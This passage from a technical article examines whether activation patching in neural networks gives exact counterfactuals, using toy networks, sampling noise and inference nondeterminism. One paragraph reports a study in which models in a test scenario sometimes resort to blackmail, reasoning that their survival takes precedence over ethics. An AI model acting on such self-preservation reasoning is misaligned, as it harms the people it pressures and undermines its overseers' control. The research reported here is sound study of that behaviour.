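The once-only assumption is false for a stored network. Running an input doesn't use it up or change the weights, and an overwritten activation doesn't persist after the run. If the computation involves no randomness, both of Holland's conditions hold. The same prompt gives the same output whenever it is run, and earlier patched runs don't affect later ones. Researchers can also copy the network and do the patched and unpatched runs at the same time. All of this requires keeping the weights. If a company replaces the model behind an online service, its users can't rerun a prompt on the old one.

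The traffic-camera example has both kinds of mechanism. Each drive happens once, but the footage is saved, so the auditors could submit the same clip with the car in blue and in red and see whether the color changes the decision for that drive. They still couldn't find out how fast the driver would have gone in a red car.

For a single forward pass, the exogenous variable is the input, so a unit is one input x. Let Yᵥ(x) be the output that the network would have given on x if the activation h had taken the value v. Pearl's three steps are now very simple:

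1. **Abduction:** the evidence includes x itself, so the updated P(u) is 1 for x and 0 for every other input. Recordings of the activations and the output add nothing, because x already determines them.
2. **Action:** replace the function that computes h with the constant v.
3. **Prediction:** run the modified network on x.

The last two steps are an ordinary patched run. Yᵥ(x) is therefore exactly the output on x under do(h = v), and its probability distribution has no spread:

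P(Yᵥ = y | input = x) = 1 if the network outputs y on x under do(h = v), and 0 otherwise

Tian and Pearl (2000) note in passing, in *Probabilities of causation*, that counterfactuals can be computed exactly in any deterministic model once the unit is known. Joshi and colleagues argue that standard patching performs only the action step, but the dispute over which rung it occupies doesn't change the value of Yᵥ(x). Researchers can compute any counterfactual they choose, but each run computes only one, and they could never compute them all because a layer may have thousands of activations with continuous values.

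The statistician Philip Dawid objected to counterfactuals on the grounds that nobody can observe them or check assumptions about them. In reply, Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, considered somebody who takes aspirin, loses a headache and wonders whether the aspirin was responsible. Pearl argued that the claim that it was responsible has consequences for the next headache, so experimenters could test it by following the same people over many headaches. This works only if the people don't change between headaches. A stored network doesn't change between runs, and researchers can rerun it on the original input instead of waiting for a similar case.

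Researchers can also check the patching procedure. Tian and Pearl point out that setting a variable to the value it already has should change nothing, a property called consistency. In medicine, this is an assumption, because a patient who receives a drug in a trial might respond differently from one who chose to take it. In a network, a researcher can test this by overwriting an activation with its own value. If the output changes, the code has a mistake.

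Statements about several hypothetical runs follow in the same way. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chat model would have refused a prompt with h set to 1 and answered it with h set to 0. The researcher carries out both runs and looks. Over many inputs, the probability of such a combination is the share of inputs that meet both conditions. With an output that is either 0 or 1, for instance:

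P(Y₁ = 1 and Y₀ = 0) = Σₓ P(x) × [Y₁(x) = 1] × [Y₀(x) = 0]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. A third hypothetical run would add a third bracket.

In medicine, this sum cannot be computed even after a perfect trial. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) sorts causal questions by the information they require. Some need only the distribution of outcomes under each treatment separately, which randomization is enough to provide. Others need the joint distribution, meaning how often each pair of outcomes would occur in the same person, and the most demanding need the outcomes of particular individuals. The individual outcomes determine the joint distribution, which in turn determines the separate ones, but neither inference works in reverse. Researchers who study a network can start with the individual outcomes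 and get both kinds of distribution by counting.

### Probabilities of causation

Tian and Pearl study three quantities that depend on pairs of outcomes. They assume that the cause and the effect each either occur or don't.

- **The probability of necessity** is the share of cases with both the cause and the effect in which the effect would not have occurred without the cause.
- **The probability of sufficiency** is the share of cases with neither in which the cause would have produced the effect.
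- **The probability of necessity and sufficiency**, or PNS, is the share of all cases in which the effect would occur with the cause and would not occur without it.

The probability of necessity matters in court, where a plaintiff may have to prove that an injury would not have happened without some exposure. In the earlier hypothetical drug example, the probability of sufficiency is the 2.2 percent chance that a patient who went untreated and died would have survived on the drug.

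Without the functions, investigators can only put limits on it. Suppose they have the hospital's records and a perfect trial. The trial shows that 25 percent of all patients would survive on the drug. According to the records, 21.5 percent of all patients took the drug and survived, and 48.3 percent went untreated and died. Tian and Pearl's formula gives an upper limit of

(0.25 − 0.215) / 0.483 = 0.072

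and a lower limit of 0. The share could be anywhere from 0 to 7.2 percent, and more patients wouldn't narrow the range.

### XOR and IGNORE

Two of the five small networks show how much a trial can miss. IGNORE computes y = h3, and XOR computes y = h1 xor h3, which is 1 if exactly one of h1 and h3 is 1. Since h3 copies b, these are network versions of Pearl's two models of Joe. Changing h1 never changes y in IGNORE but changes it on every input in XOR, in a direction that depends on b.

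Imagine a researcher who has to work like an epidemiologist. The researcher can set h1 and see the output, but has no record of b and can use each input only once. In IGNORE, the output equals b whatever the value of h1. In XOR, the output equals b when h1 is 0 and the opposite of b when h1 is 1. Because b is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, the experiment has the same results in both networks:

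P(y = 1 | do(h1 = 0)) = 0.5

P(y = 1 | do(h1 = 1)) = 0.5

The average effect of h1 is therefore zero in both. Here, the PNS is the share of inputs on which the output would be 1 with h1 set to 1 and 0 with h1 set to 0. With experimental data alone, Tian and Pearl's lower limit is the average effect, or 0 if that is negative. The upper limit is the smaller of P(y = 1 | do(h1 = 1)) and P(y = 0 | do(h1 = 0)). Both of these are 0.5, so

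0 ≤ PNS ≤ 0.5

The two networks lie at opposite ends of this range. The PNS is 0 in IGNORE and 0.5 in XOR, because in XOR setting h1 to 1 instead of 0 switches the output on whenever b is 0. The same change switches the output off when b is 1, so the two effects cancel in the average.

Recordings of the unmodified networks don't narrow the limits on the PNS, which stay at 0 and 0.5, because in both networks each of the four combinations of h1 and y occurs on a quarter of the inputs. The experiment and the recordings together allow any value from 0 to 1 for the probability of necessity. The true value is 0 in IGNORE and 1 in XOR.

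Epidemiologists can get an exact answer by assuming monotonicity, meaning the cause never prevents the effect in anybody. The PNS then equals the average effect. Here, that would give 0, which is right for IGNORE and wrong for XOR. Tian and Pearl derive a test of monotonicity that compares experimental results with observational records, but XOR passes it despite not being monotonic.

Now let the researcher run each input again. The table shows the output of both networks with h1 set to 0 and to 1.

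| Input (a, b) | IGNORE, h1 = 0 | IGNORE, h1 = 1 | XOR, h1 = 0 | XOR, h1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any one row is enough to tell the networks apart. The PNS here is the fraction of rows in which the output goes from 0 to 1, which is 0 for IGNORE and 0.5 for XOR (two of four rows). XOR also violates monotonicity, because its output goes from 1 to 0 in the other two rows.

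The researcher can do this without knowing b, by storing the input and running it twice. A record of b would also have been enough, without any reruns. Among inputs with b = 0, XOR always outputs 1 under do(h1 = 1) and 0 under do(h1 = 0), so the upper and lower bounds on the PNS are both 1. Among inputs with b = 1, both bounds are 0, and the average over the two groups is 0.5. Recording b works because inputs with the same b respond identically to changes in h1, so one can stand in for another. Holland calls this assumption unit homogeneity.

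The medical equivalent would be a record of everything about a patient that affects the outcome. Tian and Pearl consider such a record for lawsuits, where some statisticians had argued that courts should calculate the probability of necessity only among people who resemble the plaintiff. Tian and Pearl reply that, taken to the extreme, this would make the probability 0 or 1, because the description of the plaintiff would include every relevant fact. They doubt that lawmakers had this in mind, since courts have reliable data on only some of a person's features. For a network, the complete description is the input, which the researcher has.

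### Direct and indirect effects

Epidemiologists also ask how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, or mediator. A drug might work partly by changing how often patients take aspirin. Its natural direct effect is the difference it would make if each patient's aspirin use stayed at what it would have been without the drug. This combines an outcome from one hypothetical world with a mediator from another. To estimate it, epidemiologists usually assume that the outcome and mediator are independent across those worlds, but *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that no physical experiment can guarantee this. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, describe a practical case in which the assumption fails even though the treatment affects no common cause of the mediator and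 the outcome. Network researchers don't need the assumption, because they can record the mediator in one run and insert it into another. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) does this to study gender bias in language models, treating neurons as mediators and using prompts such as "The nurse said that". In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the treatment is the change of prompt from the Colosseum to the Eiffel Tower, and the mediator is the patched MLP. With the illustrative logit differences of −4 for the Colosseum prompt, 4 for the Eiffel Tower prompt and 2 after patching, the total effect is 8. The indirect effect through the MLP is 2 − (−4) = 6, and the direct effect, with the MLP held at its Eiffel Tower value, is 4 − 2 = 2.

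## Is activation patching evidence of the second or the third rung?

A patched run on a stored input gives the exact counterfactual output for that input, yet Joshi and colleagues classify activation patching as rung 2 evidence. In their view, patching shows how a behavior changes on average over a set of prompts. Claims about what the model would have done on one particular prompt belong to rung 3, and Joshi and colleagues call these "largely unverifiable" without additional supervision. They use this classification to judge what interpretability papers may claim, on the principle that evidence from one rung doesn't support claims on the rung above.

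### The case for rung 2

Joshi and colleagues use refusal as their main example. If overwriting the activations at some layer changes how often the model refuses, the rung 2 conclusion is that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions. They say this doesn't make the layer *the* refusal mechanism or show that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). On rung 3, the researcher takes one prompt that jailbroke the model, along with the recorded activations and harmful answer, and asks what change to those activations would have made the model refuse that prompt. The answer supports a claim about only that forward pass.

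In their second example, Joshi and colleagues use "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the destination prompt, for which the model outputs "Paris". They ask what the model would have output if its layer 5 activations had taken the values they take for "The Colosseum is in", and they apply Pearl's three steps to answer. The abduction step requires inferring, from the input, the output and the recorded activations, what else about the model's internal state led to "Paris". The action step puts the Colosseum activations into layer 5. The prediction step then computes the output while holding fixed whatever was inferred in the abduction step.

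On one view, standard activation patching performs only the action step of Pearl's three-step procedure for computing counterfactuals, because the other two steps, abduction and prediction, need a structural model of how latent variables interact. If this is right, most counterfactual claims in interpretability are rung 2 (interventional) claims stated in rung 3 (counterfactual) language.

*Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020) explains the standard distinction between the second and third rungs. Predicting the effect of an intervention means sampling the exogenous variables from their original distribution, while computing a counterfactual means keeping the values they had in the observed case.

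### The forward pass as the structural model

On the opposing view, researchers already have the structural model, because it is the network. McGrath and colleagues say that intervening on a network is identical to intervening in a structural causal model. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, treat the computation graph as the full causal graph and call the overwriting of an activation a "counterfactual intervention". They measure a component's importance by its indirect effect, which they define for a single input x:

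IE = m(x | z = z1) − m(x | do(z = z2))

Here m is a measure of the output (such as the logit difference), z1 is the value that component z normally takes on x, and z2 is the value that replaces it. Aaron Mueller is the first author of this survey and the second author of the paper that puts patching on rung 2, so the two positions don't come from separate groups of researchers.

In the Eiffel Tower example, abduction means identifying whatever led to "Paris" besides the recorded activations. In a deterministic forward pass, that can only be the prompt and the weights. The researcher already has both, so an ordinary patched run performs all three steps. The abduction step is easy to overlook because it consists of reusing the same prompt.

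The objection therefore fails for a single forward pass. It would succeed if something outside the prompt and the weights affected the output, such as a random draw or an instruction the researcher can't see. It would also succeed if the variables were human concepts, because the weights specify how the output depends on the activations at layer 5, but not how it depends on "the landmark is in Italy". Joshi and colleagues may have this second case in mind, since they say that structural models would clarify when counterfactuals are well defined "under explicit abstraction assumptions". But their example is about a layer's activations, for which the functions are known.

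Their own materials sometimes put patching on rung 3. The codebook for their study of claim language, described below, lists "activation patching" on rung 2, with the sample finding "Patching head 9.1 restores 80%". It lists "counterfactual patching" on rung 3, with the sample "For THIS prompt, had activation been x". Both involve the same operation on the network. A checklist at the end of the paper also puts interchange interventions, in which researchers swap activations between inputs, on rung 3, although the codebook puts one version of them on rung 2. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), a study of models that reason in activations instead of words, gives "interchange intervention" as another name for activation patching.

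For a single forward pass of a transformer on a fully recorded prompt, the definitions imply that patching and counterfactual conditioning always coincide. Joshi and colleagues leave open when the two coincide in transformers, and suggest that the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to, might create exceptions. But the residual stream is one of the network's own variables, so it adds nothing exogenous to infer. It can still make a patch hard to interpret, because later layers respond to a mixture of patched and unpatched information.

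They also ask whether anyone could construct tasks where rung 2 and rung 3 answers provably differ. The small XOR network already provides one, because h1 has an average effect of zero even though changing it changes the output on every input.

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "counterfactual". The website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, has two abstracts for *Position* that use the word differently. One uses it in Pearl's sense, for the output on the same prompt under an unobserved intervention. The other uses it for "predictions of behaviour on unseen examples", which no single patched run can verify. But whether a finding generalizes is a separate question from which rung it is on, because a researcher can know the exact counterfactual for one prompt without knowing anything about the next.

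### Changing the input instead of the activation

*The Tangled Web They Weave* takes a third position. It treats networks as deterministic structural causal models, but computes counterfactuals by changing the input rather than the activations. It changes the input gradually so that a chosen group of neurons becomes less and less active, and tests which other neurons change along the way. The network can produce every state on this path from an input alone, which isn't true of most patched states. The paper describes the procedure as abduction, action and prediction, and contrasts it with intervening on neurons directly.

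In Pearl's scheme, the action step changes one variable for the same unit, whereas changing the input changes the unit. Consider the network COPY, in which h1 and h2 both copy the input bit a and the output is y = h1. On the input (1,0), overwriting h2 with 0 leaves the output at 1. Setting h2 to 0 through the input requires changing a, which also changes h1 and the output. This makes h2 appear to affect the output when it doesn't, because a is a common cause of both.

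The paper's results contain links of this kind. In a hand-built classifier that sorts points into quadrants, the links that appear with the least suppression run in both directions between a second-layer neuron and two first-layer neurons, even though nothing in the second layer can affect the first. Such links are useful for the paper's purpose of finding groups of neurons that represent a feature together, but they aren't effects of one neuron on another.

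### Four claims about one component

Whether a patching result belongs on rung 2 or rung 3 depends on the question it is used to answer. Researchers who report a successful patch may be making any of four claims about a component, and some of these can be true while others are false, even in a tiny network. In the network OR, h1 and h2 both copy a, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1.

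| Claim about h1 | Question in OR | Answer | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on this input | On (0,0), would the output have changed if h1 had been 1? | Yes, from 0 to 1 | Rung 3: one patched run and the original run |
| Average effect | How much more often is the output 1 with h1 set to 1 than with h1 set to 0? | 100% versus 50% of inputs | Rung 2: runs on a sample of inputs |
| Necessity | On (1,0), would the output have changed if h1 had been 0? | No, because h2 is still 1 | Rung 3: one run without the component's normal value |
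| Uniqueness | Is h1 the only hidden neuron that can switch the output on at (0,0)? | No, h2 can do it too | A run for every alternative |

The average effect is on rung 2 because it requires only the distribution of outputs under each setting, not which outputs came from the same input. The average change in logit difference, for instance, is the difference between two separate averages. The share of prompts on which the answer flips also summarizes many prompts in one number, but it uses rung 3 information because counting flips requires both outputs for each prompt. XOR and IGNORE, for example, have the same averages but different flip rates.

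Joshi and colleagues place sufficiency on rung 2 and necessity on rung 3. They say that patching shows a set of components to be sufficient to shift the output on average, whereas necessity is the claim that ablating those components would have changed the output on a specific input. But this comparison changes both the number of inputs, from many to one, and the intervention, from inserting an activation to removing it. For a single input, sufficiency and necessity are both on rung 3, and each takes one run to test. They also say that the necessity test requires a structural model specifying what is held fixed, but here again the network is that model.

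They are right that neither claim implies the other. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for people who aren't experts, describes a successful patch from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt carefully: the activation was "causally sufficient to produce that behavior in the target context". *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* describes the same kind of experiment differently. Its researchers corrupt part of an input, restore one activation from the clean run and check whether the correct answer returns. They say that this identifies components that are "causally necessary" for correct predictions, but a restored answer shows only that the activation was enough in that context. To test necessity, they would have to disrupt the component in the clean run, which is the noising that Joshi and colleagues recommend alongside denoising. (Even then, a component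 could have produced the answer without being necessary, because, as Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns, such tests can miss causes when several are each enough.)

Showing that a circuit is unique depends more on the number of interventions than on the rung. Joshi and colleagues write in an appendix that the problem is "not a rung-level mismatch" but a failure to rule out alternatives, although their codebook counts the words "THE circuit" as a rung 3 claim. In OR, the run that patches h1 gives an exact rung 3 answer about h1, but h2 needs its own run. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that interpretability researchers often study, has 144 attention heads, which form about 2 × 10⁴³ sets. Researchers could compute the exact counterfactual for any one of these sets on any prompt, but there are too many to test them all.

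Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list three assumptions behind claims that patching has found a circuit. The chosen components must account for all the causal pathways, the patch must not activate parallel circuits that are normally dormant, and the metric must capture the behavior of interest. A researcher needs these assumptions to conclude that the patched components are how the model does the task, but not to report how one patch changed the logits on one prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends supporting such a conclusion with several kinds of intervention, to show that patching the circuit restores the behavior, ablating it destroys the behavior, a simpler replacement preserves the behavior, and the effect holds on new examples. These tests strengthen the conclusion but don't move it to a different rung.

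### How papers word their claims

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how often interpretability papers use language stronger than their evidence. It covered 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026. Each claim received two scores: the rung its method could establish and the rung its wording implied. "Correlates with" counted as rung 1, "causally affects" as rung 2, and "encodes", "computes" or "THE circuit" as rung 3. A claim had a gap if its wording implied a higher rung than its method could establish.

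One claim had no method to score. Of the other 185, 99 (53.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 44 to 63 percent) had a gap, meaning that the wording was on a higher rung than the method. In 76 cases the gap was one rung, typically because researchers described a patching result in words such as "performs". The other 23 went from rung 1 to rung 3, as when researchers train a probe and say that the model "encodes" a property. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers, so lack of space probably doesn't explain the wording. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified 12 claims whose gap came only from a conventional verb or the word "the", the share fell to 47.0 percent.

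Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, read the papers, picked out the claims and scored them. People defined the rungs and reviewed examples. In a check of 43 claims against the original papers, 84 percent needed no correction. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then scored all 186 claims independently from the same instructions. Joshi and colleagues measured the models' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They had decided in advance to count a value above 0.6 as substantial agreement. Alpha was 0.66 for the method's rung, but only 0.56 for the wording's rung and for the size of the gap. All seven models agreed on the wording's rung for only 34 percent of the claims.

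The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34 percent with DeepSeek V3 as the annotator to 66 percent with Mistral Large. With Opus 4.5, it was 42 percent under the fixed instructions, compared with 53.5 percent in the original, more interactive annotation. This spread is wider than the published interval, which reflects only the choice of papers. Joshi and colleagues add that agreement among the models checks consistency, not validity, because the models learned from much of the same text.

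Human annotators don't necessarily agree more. Lin and Liu had two people code 30 interpretability papers from their abstracts and basic details. The coders' alpha was 0.57 on what kind of causal claim each abstract made, though the categories differed from those in the pilot study. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements, 19 or 26 papers offered a performance measure, such as the size of a patching effect, as causal support without separately stating the assumptions that would justify the claim. Neither coder found a paper with a section devoted to those assumptions.

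The pilot study's result also depends heavily on the decision to put "encodes" on rung 3. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often use the word informally to mean "is decodable from", which is a rung 1 claim, and their checklist for authors classifies "X encodes Y" as an association. A probing paper that says "encodes" therefore has a two-rung gap under the codebook but no gap under the checklist. If all 23 two-rung gaps came from this usage, following the checklist would reduce the overall share to 76 out of 185 (41 percent), and recoding patching papers that say "encodes" would reduce it further.

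How methods are scored also matters. If a paper patches known prompts and reports the result for each one, its method reaches rung 3. There would then be no gap between the rung of the method and the rung of a claim to have found "THE circuit", even though the paper might have tested no alternative circuits.

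## When do randomness and unrecorded variables return?

A patched run gives an exact counterfactual if the network is deterministic and the researcher has recorded every outside factor that affects the output. Most patching experiments meet both conditions, because they use a stored prompt and measure logits, which the network computes before any random sampling. But a chatbot's users see randomly sampled text, often from a server that handles other people's requests at the same time, and they usually can't see the activations. In each case, something besides the prompt acts as an exogenous variable, which the researcher has to record, control or make assumptions about.

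### Sampled text

To generate text, software converts the logits into a probability for each token, and a program called a sampler picks one token at random. The network then runs again on the longer text. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, write each token as a function of two things:

T = f(D, U)

D is the list of probabilities and U is the random draw. A unit is now a prompt together with all the draws. In this case, Joshi and colleagues are right that overwriting something and rerunning the model isn't enough for a counterfactual.

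For example, Llama 3 8B, a Meta language model, generated a story about a Captain Lyra. Changing her name to Maeve in the first sentence and letting the model continue with fresh random draws answers only a rung 2 question, about the stories that tend to follow the name Maeve. The rest of the story would probably change even if the name made no difference. How the original story would have gone with the name Maeve is a rung 3 question, and the sampler has to reuse the original draws to answer it. When Chatzi and colleagues did this, the new story matched the original at first, but Maeve got her lost love back, whereas Lyra had lost everyone. The name caused this change, since the draws were the same.

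Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random-number generator at every step, so nobody has to infer the draws. This takes a few integers per token. Using the same random seed isn't enough, because the model restarts partway through the text and the first draw would go to a later token than before.

### Two samplers, two counterfactuals

Suppose a chat model can begin its reply to a prompt with "Sorry", "Sure" or "Here", with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Overwriting some activations changes these to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. If the sampler picked "Sure" in the original run, knowing both sets of probabilities also isn't enough to determine which token it would have picked in the patched run.

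One way to sample is the Gumbel-max method:

1. For each token, pick a random number r between 0 and 1 and compute g = −ln(−ln r). Statisticians call g Gumbel noise.
2. Add g to the natural logarithm of the token's probability p.
3. Choose the token with the highest total.

Over many draws, this picks each token as often as its probability requires. To get the counterfactual, the researcher keeps the noise and changes only the probabilities. If the random numbers were 0.26, 0.74 and 0.51, the totals would be:

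| Token | Noise g | p, original | ln p + g, original | p, patched | ln p + g, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | −0.30 | 0.6 | −0.81 | 0.2 | −1.91 |
| Sure | 1.20 | 0.2 | −0.41 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| Here | 0.40 | 0.2 | −1.21 | 0.4 | −0.52 |

"Sure" has the highest total both times, so the patched run would also have begun with "Sure".

Inverse transform sampling, another standard method, uses a single random number. It lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose interval contains the number.

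| Run | Sorry | Sure | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Patched | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 1 |

Any number that gave "Sure" in the original run lies between 0.6 and 0.8, so it gives "Here" in the patched run. But if the sampler lists the tokens in the order Sure, Here, Sorry, every number that gave "Sure" in the original run still gives "Sure" in the patched run. All three samplers produce the right probabilities with and without the patch, so researchers can't tell them apart by counting outputs, however many times they run the model.

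Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, found the same problem when they asked whether patients with sepsis would have survived under a different treatment policy. They proposed assuming counterfactual stability, which lets the outcome switch to an alternative only if the change multiplies the alternative's probability by more than it multiplies the original outcome's. The patch doubles the probabilities of both "Sure" and "Here", so stability rules out a switch between them. Gumbel-max sampling always satisfies stability. With only two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity, the assumption that gave the wrong answer for the XOR network.

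Nobody can test such an assumption on patients, but a language model's sampler is a program, so researchers can read its code or replace it. They need an assumption about the mechanism only when they don't know which sampler produced the text.

### When only the text survives

People often save a reply but not the random draws that produced it. If the sampler used Gumbel-max, researchers can still work out which noise values could have produced the reply. Suppose the reply in the example began with "Sorry". Stability means that no run that began with "Sure" or "Here" would switch to "Sorry" under the patch. The 20 percent of patched runs that begin with "Sorry" must therefore all come from the 60 percent that originally did. So the probability that this reply would still have begun with "Sorry" under the patch is 0.2 / 0.6, or one third, compared with 20 percent for a fresh patched run.

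Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, do this for whole sentences. For each token, their algorithm samples noise that would have made the original model choose that token, then applies the same noise to a modified model. They tested an edit to the weights of GPT2-XL that was meant to make the model place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They generated counterfactual versions of 75 sentences that had placed the museum in Paris, and 54.6 percent of these versions placed it in Rome while the rest still placed it in Paris. The edit also changed unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, typically by an edit distance of 10 to 15 percent. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other causal models would fit the same probabilities, and they defend Gumbel noise partly by its long use in research on human choices.

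Agents bring in randomness from outside the computer. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) studied a language model that configures a mobile-phone base station at an operator's request, and asked what would have happened if the operator had requested something else. They could record the model's random draws, but had to use an approximate simulator to infer network conditions such as signal strength and traffic. Their mean error for data throughput was 0.15, compared with 0.28 when they simply ran the whole system again with the new request. They could measure these errors only because the "real" phone network was also a simulation, which they reran with the same random seed.

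### Resampling long reasoning

Many current models write pages of reasoning before they answer, which can involve thousands of draws. Researchers often want to know a sentence's average effect on what follows, which doesn't require the original draws. *Thought Anchors* (2025) measures a sentence's importance by cutting the reasoning just before it, letting the model continue many times, and comparing the answers that follow different replacements for the sentence. Sentences that state plans or express doubts about earlier steps matter more than those that recall facts or carry out calculations.

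Sampling makes this kind of experiment easier to interpret. Positivity fails for the activations of a deterministic network, but it is not a problem for sampled tokens. Once the prompt and the text so far are fixed, sampling the next token is a randomized trial, and the model's output gives the probability of each treatment. Therefore, among runs that sample a particular token, the share that reach a given answer is the same as the share that would reach it if a researcher had forced that token.

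In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that one sample of a model's reasoning is not enough to support causal claims. They gave four models a scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail, and resampled the reasoning 100 times from each sentence. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect on whether the model blackmailed anyone than sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which had almost none.

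Models often return to an idea after a researcher has removed it, so Macar and colleagues calculated these effects only from continuations in which the model never returned to the idea. Selecting runs by what the model wrote later reintroduces a problem familiar from epidemiology, because runs that never return to an idea may differ in other ways that affect the decision.

Macar and colleagues also adapted mediation analysis. They took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint about a multiple-choice question, pasted the first few sentences into a prompt without the hint, and sampled the rest 100 times. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. They compare this to activation patching, with text in place of activations. Their result averages over random draws, so it belongs on rung 2. An investigator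 who wants to know why an agent sent a particular email would need the random draws from that run.

Researchers can also remove the random draws by always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding). Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, did this with Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on puzzles that required looking up a chain of facts. Patching the activations at a reasoning step with those from a run in which the step had a different result changed the final answer to the predicted one in 76.9 percent of cases. Editing the text of the step did so in 88.2 percent. Each comparison is an exact counterfactual, but only for the model under greedy decoding. Chatzi and colleagues cite evidence that models perform worse when they generate text this way.

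Controlling the random draws can help even when researchers only want averages. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) compares models by giving them the same random draws. On benchmark tests, this led to the same conclusions as independent draws with up to 75 percent fewer samples.

### Rounding errors and other people's requests

Greedy decoding should produce the same text every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) describes a test of this in which Alibaba's Qwen3-235B received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

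The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. Running the same batch again gives the same result, but users don't control how many other people are using the server. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that rounding changes the chosen token only when its effect is larger than the gap between the two most probable tokens. In a long text, one such change can alter everything generated after it.

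Epidemiologists usually assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome. Vaccines are the standard exception, since a vaccinated neighbor is less likely to infect you. This is called interference, and batching is a mild form of it. The contents of other people's requests don't affect the reply, but the number of requests can. *Detent* (2026) lists several ways this can happen, including changes in which kernels (small GPU programs) the server runs and how it divides a prompt into pieces.

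With interference, one unit's outcome depends on what happens to the others. Epidemiologists sometimes respond by assigning whole villages to a treatment instead of individuals. In a patching experiment, researchers can keep the batch the same across runs. If the unpatched prompts run in batches of 32 and the patched prompts run one at a time, any difference could come from the patch or from the batch size. The earlier check of overwriting an activation with its own value needs the same precaution, because otherwise a change in the output could come from rounding rather than a mistake in the code. Rounding errors are usually tiny compared with a patching effect of several logits, so they matter mainly for very small effects and for long texts.

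A company that runs a public server can't keep its batches the same, but it can use kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With such kernels, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. These kernels are slower, however. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request that needed such kernels could reduce the throughput of its whole batch by 56 percent. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the shape of the batch instead of changing the arithmetic, and this added only 5.4 to 6.9 percent to the running time.

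### Models behind an interface

Many of the most capable models are available only through an interface that accepts prompts and returns text. Users can change the prompt, but they can't read or overwrite activations. They may not know whether the company has recently replaced the model or what instructions it has added to the prompt.

Randomization is again the main remedy for unrecorded variables. A user who wants to know whether a polite prompt gets fewer refusals than a rude one can send both repeatedly, in random order, over several days. Any updates, hidden instructions and changes in server load will then affect both versions about equally. This ordinary randomized trial estimates an average effect with a margin of error.

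No trial of this kind can reveal the mechanism. The small networks COPY and OR give the same output on every input, although h2 affects the output only in OR. If both were behind an interface, no number of prompts would distinguish them. To settle the question, the company would have to release the weights or run the patching experiment itself.

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that tries to answer rung 3 questions from samples alone, so it works on closed models. In the paper's example, an agent in a game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The question is what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to confront the animal. Reusing the token-level noise makes "2" more likely, which turns a cautious agent into a reckless one. The paper's method instead classifies the original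 action as cautious and makes cautious actions more likely in the new situation. It predicts what an agent with the same tendency would have done, rather than what the same program would have printed with the same draws. The answer therefore depends on who defines the tendency.

### What learned features leave out

Researchers can also create an unobserved variable themselves. When a sparse autoencoder breaks an activation h down into learned features, something is always left over:

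h = ĥ + e

ĥ is the reconstruction from the features and e is the reconstruction error. If researchers replace h with ĥ and then study the features, they are studying a slightly different network.

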